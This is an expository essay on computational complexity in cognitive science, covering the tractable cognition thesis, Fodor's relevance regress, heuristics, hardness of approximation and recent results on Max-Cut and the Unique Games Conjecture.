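One objection is that the brain works in parallel, whereas these running times count steps taken one at a time. Van Rooij replies that even a hundredfold increase in speed, whether from faster hardware or from 100 parallel channels, hardly helps with exponential growth. It lets an exhaustive search handle fewer than seven additional elements. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons worked as a separate processor, with no loss from coordination, the search could handle about 36 more. Parallel processing helps much more when a problem is already tractable. A million units that each performed 100 steps a second could solve the coherence problem with 100 beliefs and ten conflicts in about ten seconds if the work were split evenly, but they would need 400 trillion years to try every division of the beliefs.

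The brain is also not a Turing machine, the idealised computer that theorists use to define running time. Van Rooij responds with the Invariance thesis, which holds that the running times of all reasonable machines, including neural networks, differ by at most a polynomial amount. If so, a problem that takes exponential time on one of them takes exponential time on all. The thesis is widely accepted but unproven, and quantum computers may be an exception. But nobody knows a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and the general quantum search method only reduces 2^n trials to about 2^(n/2). If thinking is not computation of any sort, van Rooij's starting point is wrong and the theorems have no bearing on psychology.

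Besold and Robere address the objection that real inputs may be too small for growth rates to matter. They reply that a hardness result still limits how large a case a finite system can solve comfortably. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* adds that exponential tasks need more resources than a brain could plausibly have, unless the input is very small. Some inputs are that small, and if a capacity never handles more than a dozen items, exhaustive search needs only 4,096 trials. NP-hardness is then no reason to revise the theory.

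The appeal to small inputs is weaker for judgments of relevance. If any belief might matter, the input is everything the person believes. It becomes small only after some process has selected a few candidates, and a theory of relevance has to explain that selection.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argued in *Harman's Hardness Arguments* (1991) that philosophers conclude too much from computational hardness. Gilbert Harman had claimed that rational belief must be all-or-nothing because updating the probabilities of n beliefs could take 2ⁿ additions. Millgram replied that this is the worst case, in which every belief bears directly on every other. His own beliefs about the corner grocery store, for example, bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only through whether the newspaper he buys there is a genuine copy of the New York Times. If the connections between beliefs form a tree, updating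 takes time proportional to the longest path through it.

Harman also thought that people should revise their beliefs for overall coherence instead of tracking the reasons for each one, because nobody can remember so many reasons. Millgram pointed out that a computer can easily store reasons and delete any belief that loses its support. He suspected that coherence was the harder task, and Thagard and Verbeurgt credit him with the conjecture they later proved.

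He also rejected the rule that it is rational to adopt an easier method whenever a better one is too hard. Suppose a student fails a mathematics exam because he has a mental block. A sufficiently detailed model of his mind would show that the correct methods were too hard for him, so his mistakes would be rational under this rule, and the same reasoning would excuse anything anyone did.

The tractable cognition thesis is about what people compute, not what they ought to compute, so this criticism does not affect it. Millgram's point about worst cases does affect it, at least in the polynomial version. An NP-hard function can still describe a capacity correctly on all the inputs people meet, if those inputs have a convenient structure. The FPT-Cognition thesis accounts for this by requiring the theorist to name the structure. Millgram asked the same of Harman, who had not identified any feature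 of real belief systems that would make coherence manageable. But people could rely on a structure that no theorist has identified, so failing to find a small parameter does not refute a theory.

### After the exponential time hypothesis

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 did not affect the positive results, because an algorithm for the coherence problem works whichever conjectures turn out to be false. Proofs of W[1]-hardness also remain valid because they are reductions, but they are evidence of intractability only if FPT ≠ W[1].

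The conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1] lost one of its supports when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum recall in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that the hypothesis implies that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. Refuting the hypothesis would refute the conjecture only if the converse also held, which nobody has shown, according to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*.

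Researchers had made partial progress towards such a result. They defined a class M[1], which lies inside W[1], and showed that FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to one version of the exponential time hypothesis. The new algorithms refute that version as well, so M[1] equals FPT. Whether W[1] also equals FPT is still open.

The party example shows why the new algorithms do not settle the question. To find ten compatible guests among 1,000, a program can write each choice as a ten-digit binary number, which takes only 100 variables. But it also needs clauses to stop each incompatible pair from filling any two of the ten places, up to about 45 million clauses with 20 variables each. Splitting these into clauses of three would add so many variables that the advantage of starting with only 100 is lost. Clique has also become somewhat easier, though Brunner and colleagues report that a new algorithm improves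 only a constant in the exponent for a version of the problem where k grows with the network.

The refutation did change some estimates of how fast the work must grow with the parameter. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the factor 2ᵏ in the problem of removing k guests could not be reduced to anything subexponential in k. That bound no longer holds, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* lists Vertex Cover among the problems that gain from the new algorithms. Under the weaker satisfiability hypothesis, the exponent still cannot fall from k to k⁰·⁹⁹. Given Majdoddin's break-even points, nothing changes in practice at the sizes a mind could handle.

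Molter shows that many of the old bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1] instead, in a slightly weaker form that excludes only algorithms for which one can compute when a given saving begins. Under one of these bounds, the exponent in the running time for satisfiability with clauses of any length must stay roughly proportional to the number of variables. This bound carries over to relevance because treewidth is always lower than the number of variables, and adding "and x" to a formula, as in Kwisthout's proof, does not raise the treewidth unless the formula is trivial. So if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm of the kind Molter's bounds exclude can judge relevance in time that is subexponential in the treewidth and polynomial in the length of the formula.

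## Whether heuristics can pick out what is relevant without assuming it

If no fast method judges relevance correctly in every case, people must rely on heuristics that sometimes get it wrong. Fodor thought appealing to heuristics explained nothing, because an agent would have to know what is relevant before it could use a heuristic for relevance.

### Fodor's regress

In 1987 Fodor argued against the "sleeping dog" strategy, the rule that an agent should leave a belief alone unless something indicates a change. An agent can't apply the rule until it knows what counts as a change. To show this, Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge comes on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and an agent that counted this as a change would never finish updating its beliefs. People ignore fridgeons because they can already tell that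 fridgeons don't matter, which is the ability the rule was supposed to explain.

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor turned to the choice between heuristics. As Chow summarises the argument, an agent with several heuristics has to decide which to use, then how to decide that, and so on. Both arguments depend on three premises:

1. A heuristic gives good answers only in suitable cases.
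2. An agent that uses a heuristic has to tell whether the present case is suitable.
3. To tell this, the agent has to judge what is relevant about the case.

If all three are true, heuristics presuppose the ability they were meant to explain, and adding another heuristic to choose among the heuristics raises the same problem again.

The hardness theorems support the premise that heuristics work only in suitable cases, and so do everyday examples. Asked which of two German cities is larger, a person who has heard of only one can choose that one. This works remarkably well, but it misleads someone who has heard of the smaller city only because an aunt lives there.

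It is much less clear that the agent has to check whether a case is suitable. A frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things doesn't first consider whether they are insects. In most ponds they usually are, so the frog eats well even though it occasionally snaps at something inedible. Chow suggests that some human heuristics may also be built in, so people use them without choosing to, and that a few surface features of a task may trigger others. Five yes-or-no features have only 32 combinations, and a table could assign a heuristic to each. Looking up an entry takes no further heuristic, so the regress ends there. The agent will sometimes use the wrong heuristic, as people do.

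Something still had to choose the right five features, perhaps a programmer for a machine, and evolution or learning for an animal. Natural selection can do this without judging relevance, because animals that respond to useless features leave fewer descendants. The regress therefore doesn't prove that heuristics are impossible, but it does show that a list of heuristics is an incomplete explanation without an account of why they suit the world. Appealing to evolution may not make the problem any easier, since Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that it moves the intractability to evolution.

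Fodor also argued that central thought could not be computation at all. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, call this the Globality Argument. A computer responds to the form of a symbol, and the form is the same wherever the symbol occurs. But the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to fly there. Fodor inferred that a thought's effect on a plan cannot depend on the thought's form, because a fixed feature would complicate every plan equally.

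Ludwig and Schneider reply that one of the argument's premises is false by Fodor's own definitions. The inference also fails for ordinary objects. A key has the same shape everywhere but opens only some doors. Similarly, a planner can detect the problem with the sailing trip from fixed symbols alone if "wind" is among the preconditions of sailing but not of flying. The planner still has to find that precondition among everything else in its memory, which is a separate problem.

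### Searching little without ruling anything out

Fodor held that a system can avoid the relevance problem only if it is "encapsulated", meaning that it can draw on just a small store of information. He thought vision was encapsulated. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the visual system has no access to that person's beliefs. Deliberation can draw on anything a person knows, so it is not encapsulated.

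The philosophers Richard Samuels and Peter Carruthers replied that a search is tractable if it examines few items, even if it could examine any of them. An example is Take the Best, a heuristic that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed for choosing between two options. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person goes through clues, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that favours one city. The clues might include whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. Any belief could serve as a clue, but the person rarely needs more than a few.

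In *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, the Spanish translation of an essay on simple heuristics, Carruthers (2008) distinguishes two kinds of encapsulation. A strongly encapsulated system can never use information from outside its own store. A weakly encapsulated system can use only what its store contains at the moment, but the contents can change. His example of weak encapsulation is SOAR, a program that attaches a set of relevant information to each goal. While SOAR works on a goal, it can use only that set, which it can revise as it learns. Carruthers argues that weak encapsulation is enough to keep thinking tractable.

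Fodor wrote that consulting all of one's beliefs was the only guaranteed way to judge relevance. Samuels answered that "guarantees are beside the point", since people often fail to see what is relevant. He suspected that they fail when they would have to consult too many of their beliefs.

Fodor's main evidence that people can take account of everything they believe was an analogy with science, where a fact from any field may turn out to support or refute a theory. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker objects that Fodor credits individual common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* defends the comparison between everyday thought and science, though not exactly as Fodor made it. Even if the analogy holds, it does not show that anyone judges relevance both quickly and reliably, because scientists overlook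 relevant facts for decades.

Take the Best is fast because it uses few clues, but it succeeds because those clues are good and come in a good order. A person who compared cities by the length of their names would stop just as soon and learn nothing. Most of the judgement about relevance has therefore already been made once the clues are ranked.

A search engine can produce such a ranking without understanding what it ranks. In *Global abductive inference and authoritative sources* (2002), Andy Clark draws on a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised for the web. Kleinberg gave each page two scores, one as an authority and one as a guide. A page's authority score is the sum of the guide scores of the pages that link to it, and its guide score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The definitions are circular, but if every page starts with the same scores,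 repeating the calculation and rescaling the results soon produces a stable ranking. The method takes little computation because it reuses the judgements of the many people who decided what to link to. Clark suggests that the brain could use the links between pieces of knowledge in a similar way. Past experience would have to provide those links.

### Following effect and effort

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson deny that people take all the available evidence into account, which is the ability Fodor wanted to explain. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson 1996) describes someone deciding what to cook for Granny. The cook remembers that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, and so chooses that dish. The cook forgets that she once complained that good veal is impossible to find, but the choice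 is still reasonable. Someone who insisted on considering all the available evidence would end up with very few beliefs. The thesis *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* likewise objects that Fodor relied on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet.

Sperber and Wilson use "relevance" to mean a balance between the effort of processing a piece of information and its cognitive effect, which is the beliefs it allows someone to form or revise. Suppose a lottery offers prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "you have won one of the prizes", because it has more effect for about the same effort. A third message is that either you have not won $500 or the square root of 2,207 is not 49, but not both. Since 49 squared is 2,401, this also means you have won $500, but it is less relevant because it takes more work to understand.

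Nobody can know the effect of a piece of information before processing it, so people have to start by selecting information that is easy to process. They attend to whatever stands out and consider it alongside whatever comes easily to mind. This strategy can work because ease is related to usefulness. Evolution and learning have made people notice sudden noises and approaching objects, and the sight of a snake brings beliefs about snakes to mind.

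Several trains of thought then compete for resources. The mind puts more effort into those whose effects are increasing and, after a grace period, drops those that produce nothing. It can do this without calculating any totals, just as a walker in fog can climb a hill by feeling which way the ground rises. This is Sperber and Wilson's answer to the problem of when to stop thinking, which Fodor called Hamlet's problem. It also explains why nobody thinks about fridgeons. Nothing further follows from a particle being a fridgeon, whereas food in a fridge will keep longer.

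A heuristic that follows only local improvements may settle on an option that is better than those nearby and miss the best one. Sperber and Wilson admit that their mechanism would abandon some promising ideas too early and keep some useless ones too long. Their critics Dan Chiappe and Andre Kukla objected that the theory leaves largely unspecified which pieces of information memory stores together, so its supporters could choose the groupings to fit any result. Sperber and Wilson concede that they have no theory of memory of their own, but reply that psychologists can test particular groupings with priming experiments, which measure whether thinking of one thing makes another easier to recall. Without such independent evidence, saying that an idea "came easily to mind" would only restate the fact that people thought of the right thing.

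### Letting later thoughts overturn earlier ones

If the first considerations an agent thinks of may be the wrong ones, it should be able to revise its decision as it thinks of more. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui, 1989) treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a more detailed analysis can defeat. In Loui's example, a traveller at an airport is choosing between an Alfa Romeo and an economy car. The economy car has a value of 2, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the traveller's department will pay for the Alfa.

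| Considerations | Value of Alfa if department pays | Value of Alfa if it doesn't | Expected value of Alfa | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and the pleasure of driving the Alfa | 10 | −1 | 3.4 | Alfa |
| The same, plus the department chairman's reaction | 8 | −4 | 0.8 | Economy car |

The second argument defeats the first because it is based on everything in the first, plus something more. A third argument, perhaps that the chairman never looks at receipts, could defeat the second and so restore the first.

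Under Loui's proposal, the agent never needs a complete list of relevant considerations. Loui writes that the proposal avoids the regress "by not requiring that it get started". He imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport. Raiffa asks for all the relevant considerations. Loui has no time for that, so Raiffa asks for the important ones, and Loui asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could suggest modelling the expected loss from leaving each one out, which would start the regress. Or he could suggest starting with whatever comes to mind and refining the model later, which is Loui's method.

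The disadvantage is that the decision can depend on when time runs out. If the traveller had to decide before thinking of the chairman, they would rent the Alfa. Loui accepts this, and leaves the question of which search strategies are good to be settled beforehand. He also gives the agent no arguments for acting now, because it would then have to decide whether to look for a counterargument, which is Hamlet's problem again. The agent therefore has no indication of how likely further thought is to change its mind.

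### A causal search that can stop early

For questions about causes, Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos describe a search that does indicate how much the answer could still change. They assume that the agent stores its knowledge as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects and each event has a place in time. Suppose the agent wants to know how probable an event is, given some earlier evidence. The search works as follows:

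1. Start at the event in question and retrieve only its direct causes.
2. Calculate the event's probability for every combination of values that these causes could have. The correct answer lies between the lowest and the highest of these probabilities.
3. Stop if this range is narrow enough for the purpose.
4. Otherwise, retrieve the causes of those causes and calculate a new range. Continue until the range is narrow enough or the search reaches the evidence, which gives the exact answer.

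The range is correct because the earlier evidence can affect the event only through the causes that the search has retrieved. The correct answer is therefore a weighted average of the probabilities in step 2, so it must lie within their range. If some evidence is more recent than the point the search has reached, the search includes it and works backwards from it too.

Their main example has an infinite amount of relevant evidence. Imagine a machine that is either working or faulty each day and has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same state until the next. A gauge reports its state correctly 80 per cent of the time, and has read "working" every day for ever. How likely is the machine to work tomorrow? Every past reading is relevant, but the search can work backwards from tomorrow one step at a time, which gives these ranges:

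| Steps back | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 35% | 88% |
| 3 | 64% | 87% |
| 4 | 80% | 87% |
| 5 | 85% | 87% |

After three steps the agent knows that the machine will probably work, and further steps can only make the estimate more precise. The method can stop partway because it uses the order of events in time. Earlier methods also worked backwards from a question, but they could not determine how the events they had retrieved were related to the rest of the network, so stopping early could lead to errors.

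Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos predict from this that people judging how likely an effect is will not think of its later consequences. Psychologists could test this by asking people to think aloud as they make the judgment.

The search answers part of Fodor's challenge. It excludes no belief in advance and never has to examine one that has no causal path to the question. But the arrows already record what directly affects what, and the search will not find a connection whose arrow is missing. A single step can also take a lot of computation, since an event with 30 direct causes, each either present or absent, has more than a billion combinations to check.

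Rare events cause a further difficulty, because the range of possible probabilities allows for every value that a cause could have, however improbable. For example, a burst of radiation that knocked out London's power would stop the underground, so the lowest possible probability of reaching Trafalgar Square stays near zero until the search has taken into account how unlikely such a burst is. To get a useful answer sooner, an agent would have to ignore some possibilities, and it would need another heuristic to choose which ones.

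### What Chow thinks the heuristics leave out

Chow accepts that heuristics can limit how much an agent considers, but objects that this does not ensure it considers the right things. Programs that search successfully do not persuade him, because their programmers decided beforehand which information mattered. Adding that an agent stops when it has found something good enough does not help unless we know how it sets this standard and recognises that it has met it.

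Yet Chow does not think that people have some other means of finding everything that is relevant. He calls one thing objectively relevant to another if changing the first would change the second, whether or not anyone knows this. The motion of objects on Earth was relevant to the motion of the planets long before Newton discovered the connection. In everyday life, nobody makes sure that they have found everything that is relevant in this sense.

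In Chow's view, people succeed because their memories are well organised. He compares memory to a bookcase with hundreds of books. *The Hound of the Baskervilles* is easy to find if the books are ordered by author, takes a little longer if they are grouped by genre, and could be anywhere if they are in no order. How well a way of searching works therefore depends on how the books are arranged. Chow suggests that people may store knowledge in linked mental files, so that thinking of one thing activates others.

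However, Chow changes the problem. He first defines the epistemological problem as how an agent manages to consider mostly relevant things. He then argues that people fail to solve it because they do not make sure they have considered everything relevant, which is a much stronger demand. The person cooking for Granny considers only relevant facts but misses one about veal. So people may often solve the problem as Chow first defined it, perhaps because their memory is well organised. Chow says that memory reflects what is relevant in the world to the extent that it tracks the truth, but he does not explain how it comes to do so.

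### Whether finding relevance is computation

A more radical response is that no algorithm explains how people find what is relevant. John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards laid the groundwork for this view in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012). They compared relevance to biological fitness. Fit organisms share no single feature that makes them fit, so Darwin explained how organisms become adapted. Vervaeke and his colleagues argued that, similarly, there can be no theory of what all relevant things have in common, only a theory of how agents come to treat things as relevant. They called this process relevance realization.

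In their account, relevance realization balances opposing pressures, such as using an option known to work (exploitation) and trying new ones (exploration). They thought that rules for manipulating symbols could not explain this, because a symbol already represents some aspects of a thing and leaves out others. But this argument does not rule out other kinds of computation. Balancing exploration and exploitation, for example, is a standard problem in machine learning, and many algorithms address it.

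Johannes Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke, go further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). They argue that an algorithm can only solve a problem that somebody has already made precise, whereas an organism first has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. They think this step cannot be formalised, so algorithms can never capture it completely. They hold that all organisms, even bacteria, can do it because they maintain and adapt themselves.

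Such views rest partly on the number of possibilities. In the lecture *Ep. 27 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Problem Formulation*, Vervaeke points out that for very many problems the brain could not search every possibility, even if each connection between neurons explored a different path. This rules out exhaustive search but not computation, since a sorting program can put names in order without trying every arrangement.

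The point about ill-defined problems is more serious. It resembles Kwisthout's complaint that complexity theorists begin after someone has decided what to represent. A standard solver fails on the chessboard puzzle because nobody gave it a variable for colour. But a program can change how it represents a problem. Some methods for satisfiability can define new variables as they go, which makes short proofs of the chessboard result possible. Finding useful definitions is hard, but that doesn't show that it requires something other than computation.

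Relevance in Kwisthout's sense is computable, since a program can go through every row of the table, however long it takes. The hardness theorems therefore do not show that no algorithm can judge relevance. Proving that no algorithm can answer a question requires an exact definition of the question. Alan Turing had one when he proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If relevance realization cannot be formalised, no such proof about it is possible, and the case against algorithms has to rest on philosophical argument. That argument has to show more than that algorithms cannot capture relevance completely, because people overlook relevant things too.

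The appeal to life concerns a different sense of relevance. Food is relevant to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive, and perhaps nothing is relevant to a machine in this sense. But where an agent's goal came from is a separate question from which facts bear on achieving it. The planner of Silver and colleagues had no stake in its tasks and still learned which objects to consider. A defender of Jaeger and colleagues could point out that, for the planners discussed so far, researchers had already chosen the goal and described the objects, while an organism has to do this for itself. This would support the claim that no computer could do the same only if there were a reason why choosing goals and descriptions cannot be computation, and the fact that organisms do it is not such a reason. Some programmers have based software on relevance realization, which would make little sense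 if no part of it were computable.

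## Why approximation does not remove the hardness, and why restricting the inputs can

Van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2012 that an explanation of any cognitive capacity fails if it says the mind computes an intractable function by means of a fast heuristic. Their argument applies to the proposal that people compute relevance approximately, using heuristics.

### A fast heuristic computes a different function

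If P differs from NP, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard function gives the wrong output for some inputs, so it computes a different function. Suppose a psychologist claims that people consider every belief that bears on a decision, and that they do so by retrieving whatever comes easily to mind. If Granny's complaint about veal does not come easily to mind, the cook choosing a dish for her should still take it into account according to the first claim, but the heuristic would miss it. If the cook does miss it, people do not consider every relevant belief, and if the cook thinks of it anyway, the heuristic cannot explain how.

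Van Rooij and colleagues recommend replacing the original function with the one the heuristic computes. The theory is then consistent and tractable, but the psychologist has to specify which beliefs come to mind in which situations, rather than say only that people use a heuristic.

The argument does not apply to a theorist who uses relevance only as a standard. A chess coach can judge moves by how close they come to the best one without claiming that anybody computes the best one. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that questions about standards are separate. But a psychological theory should predict which mistakes people will make, and a standard does not do that.

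One objection is that the heuristic may be wrong only very rarely. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that it must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could store the correct answers in a table and check the table first, which would give a fast exact method. But infinitely many mistakes can still be rare. A program that classifies every whole number as not a perfect square is wrong infinitely often, but only 1,000 times in the first million numbers. The theory would still be false for some inputs, though perhaps for none that a psychologist ever tests.

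A better objection is that the heuristic is right on every input people encounter. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the capacity is then the original function restricted to those inputs. This restricted function is tractable, and the "heuristic" is an exact method for computing it. They accept theories of this kind but require the theorist to say which inputs are included and why. Otherwise, the theorist could exclude each failure after the fact by calling it irrelevant.

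Carruthers and Gigerenzer suggest that a mind may have many heuristics, each good for some cases, but these help only if the mind can tell which one to trust. For example, if one rule always answers "relevant" and another always answers "irrelevant", one of them is right for each belief, but choosing between them is the original problem. When a program can quickly score any proposed answer to a problem, it could run all the heuristics and keep the best result. So if such a problem is NP-hard, no fixed set of fast heuristics includes a correct one for every input unless P equals NP.

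### Behaving "as if" one computed it

Many psychologists derive their theories by rational analysis, a method that John Anderson proposed in 1990. They work out which behaviour would be best given a person's goals and environment, then test whether people behave that way. Computing the best behaviour is often NP-hard. Chater and Oaksford answered that this does not matter, because people only behave as if they made the calculations. Similarly, aerodynamics helps to explain the shape of a bird's wing even though birds do no aerodynamic calculations.

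In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) distinguish five meanings of "as if" and reject each as a general way around intractability.

| How people might get the answers | Reply |
|---|---|
| By a physical process that is not computation | No known physical process solves NP-hard problems quickly. Claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins do so have failed. |
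| By unconscious or neural processes | The theorems cover every algorithm, however the brain carries it out. |
| From answers that evolution or learning worked out earlier | People deal with endlessly many new inputs, so the answers cannot all be stored. |
| By heuristics | A heuristic computes a different function. |
| By approximation | Many of these functions are also intractable to approximate. |

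Storing the answers in a table works for the few surface features that Chow had in mind, but a table for 100 yes-or-no features would need about 10³⁰ entries.

Van Rooij and colleagues do accept one version of "as if", in which people might compute a restricted, tractable function that matches the intractable one on ordinary inputs. An observer who saw only ordinary inputs could not tell the two functions apart. This version is testable because it predicts that performance will break down when an experimenter goes beyond the ordinary range, just as birds fly well in ordinary weather but not in a sufficiently violent and irregular storm. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow a theorist to keep an intractable function as a working hypothesis until someone identifies the restricted one.

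### A good score and a right answer

The word "approximation" covers two different aims. A method can aim for a score close to the best possible score, or for an answer that closely resembles the best answer. Suppose a detective wants to know who took a cake, how they got in and when. The evidence gives these probabilities, with the other five combinations sharing the remaining 20 per cent:

| Explanation | Probability | Details shared with the most probable explanation |
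|---|---|---|
| Ann, through the kitchen, before lunch | 40% | 3 of 3 |
| Ben, through the garden, after lunch | 39% | 0 of 3 |
| Ann, through the kitchen, after lunch | 1% | 2 of 3 |

The explanation with Ben has 97.5 per cent of the best score but differs from the best explanation in every detail. The last explanation differs from it only in the time but is very improbable. Whether to aim for a similar score or similar content depends on the purpose. A traveller loses little by taking a route 2 per cent longer than the shortest one, even if it uses entirely different streets. A detective has to identify the culprit, so accusing Ben is not a partial success just because that explanation's probability is close to the best one's 40 per cent.

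Van Rooij and colleagues proved in 2012 that, unless P = NP, no fast method for many NP-hard problems can guarantee an answer with at most a fixed number of mistakes. Suppose a fast heuristic for Thagard and Verbeurgt's coherence problem never misclassified more than three of 100 beliefs. Only 166,751 divisions of the beliefs differ from the heuristic's answer in three places or fewer, so a program could find the exact solution by scoring them all and keeping the best. With n beliefs, the number of divisions to check grows only as n³, so the whole procedure would be fast and P would equal NP.

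Guaranteeing that a heuristic makes only a small percentage of mistakes can also be intractable. We can treat 1,000 separate copies of a network of 100 beliefs as one network of 100,000. If a heuristic made fewer than 1,000 mistakes, at least one copy would contain none, and a program could find it by scoring the heuristic's answer for each copy. So a heuristic that was always more than 99 per cent correct on networks of 100,000 beliefs could be used to solve every network of 100 exactly.

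Lower standards do not always help either. Cherniak required only that a rational agent's inferences be better than random guesses. But if a fast method answered every satisfiability question correctly with probability at least 51 per cent, one could run it 50,000 times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Most experts believe that no such fast method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues require only a probability above 50 per cent, which is too weak for this argument because the advantage over guessing could shrink as the formula grows. A program can get such an advantage by trying one random assignment and, if it fails, answering almost at random. With 100 variables, its advantage may be less than one part in 10³⁰, which is too small to be useful.

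Whether an approximate solution can be found efficiently depends on how good it must be. If every clause of a formula has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

### Approximating the most probable explanation

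The detective's task is an example of what statisticians call finding the most probable explanation. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses, and a network that records how probable each event is given its direct causes. The output is the most probable combination of true and false values for the hypotheses, given the observations. Theories that treat the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, which updates probabilities from evidence, often include this task.

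The task is NP-hard, and supporters of these theories often reply that the brain approximates. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, point out that earlier theorems rule out approximation as a general solution. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

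Even a very rough approximation is hard to guarantee, as a short construction shows. Suppose a coin toss sets each variable of a formula F. An alarm sounds if F is true or if a fault occurs, and the chance of a fault is one in a million. The task is to find the most probable explanation when the alarm sounds. If F is satisfiable, any satisfying assignment without a fault is about a million times as probable as any explanation that includes a fault. A method that always found an explanation at least a thousandth as probable as the best one would therefore find a satisfying assignment whenever one existed.

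*Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) adds two more kinds of approximation, in which the method returns either one of the few most probable explanations or, with high probability, the best one. Both are also intractable in general.

Researchers who program such approximations often find that they run fast and give good answers. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, the programs succeed on only some inputs, while the theory covers all of them. They therefore recommend stating which restriction makes the inputs easy. Finding the most probable explanation and judging relevance, for example, are both tractable for networks of low treewidth.

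The related task of calculating the probability of a single event also needs a limit on the number of values per variable, as Kwisthout (2016) explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. With 1,000 variables and a treewidth of 5, the calculation takes very roughly 64,000 steps if each variable has two values and a billion if each has ten. The treewidth here has to be measured after linking all the direct causes of each event to one another, so a single event with 30 direct causes makes it at least 30.

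Another option is to restrict the answer, by requiring one explanation to be far more probable than all the others together. Random sampling can then sometimes find that explanation, even in a network of high treewidth. This would suit a detective with overwhelming evidence against Ann, but not one who has to choose between explanations with probabilities of 40 and 39 per cent.

### Max-Cut and the Unique Games Conjecture

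For some problems, researchers know exactly the best score a fast method can guarantee. The best-known case is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A random split puts half the lines between the groups on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that, on average, puts at least 87.8 per cent as many lines between the groups as the best split does.

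Their method represents each point by an arrow of length one from a shared centre, and turns the arrows so that linked points have arrows as far apart as possible. The best arrangement is easy to compute because the number of dimensions is not limited. The program then slices through the centre at random and groups the points on each side. If three points are all linked to each other, their arrows end up 120 degrees apart. Any slice separates one arrow from the other two and so cuts two of the three links, which is the maximum.

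The figure of 87.8 per cent comes from the least favourable angle between two arrows, about 134 degrees. At this angle, a random slice separates the arrows 74 per cent of the time, while the line between them counts as 84 per cent cut in the arrangement's score. The ratio of these two numbers, before rounding, is 87.8 per cent. Since the arrangement's total score is at least as high as the best division's, a random slice cuts, on average, at least 87.8 per cent as many lines as the best division does.

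Until 2026, theorists had proved only that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17, or 94.1 per cent, as *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) recounts. This left open whether any feasible method could guarantee more than 87.8 per cent. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implied that none could.

The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network. Each line between two points has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find one by trying each colour for a single point, because the rules then determine the colours of all the points connected to it. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys, say, 99 per cent of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more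 than 1 per cent.

An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also includes a separate, direct proof that guaranteeing any fixed share above the Goemans–Williamson figure for Max-Cut is NP-hard. If the best division cuts 10,000 lines, a fast method can guarantee about 8,780 on average, but a fast method with a general guarantee of 8,800 would imply that P equals NP. According to *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026), Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that the conjecture implies a similar threshold for every problem of satisfying as many constraints of a given type as possible.

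The Goemans–Williamson method also works if lines have weights and if some lines must, where possible, have both ends in the same group. This is the coherence problem, so 87.8 per cent is also the best share of the maximum coherence that a fast method can guarantee. That guarantee does not usefully limit how many beliefs the method gets wrong, as the case of Ann and Ben illustrates. The new proof changes little for relevance, because the theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues had already ruled out a fast method that guarantees a relevant set within any constant factor of the smallest size.

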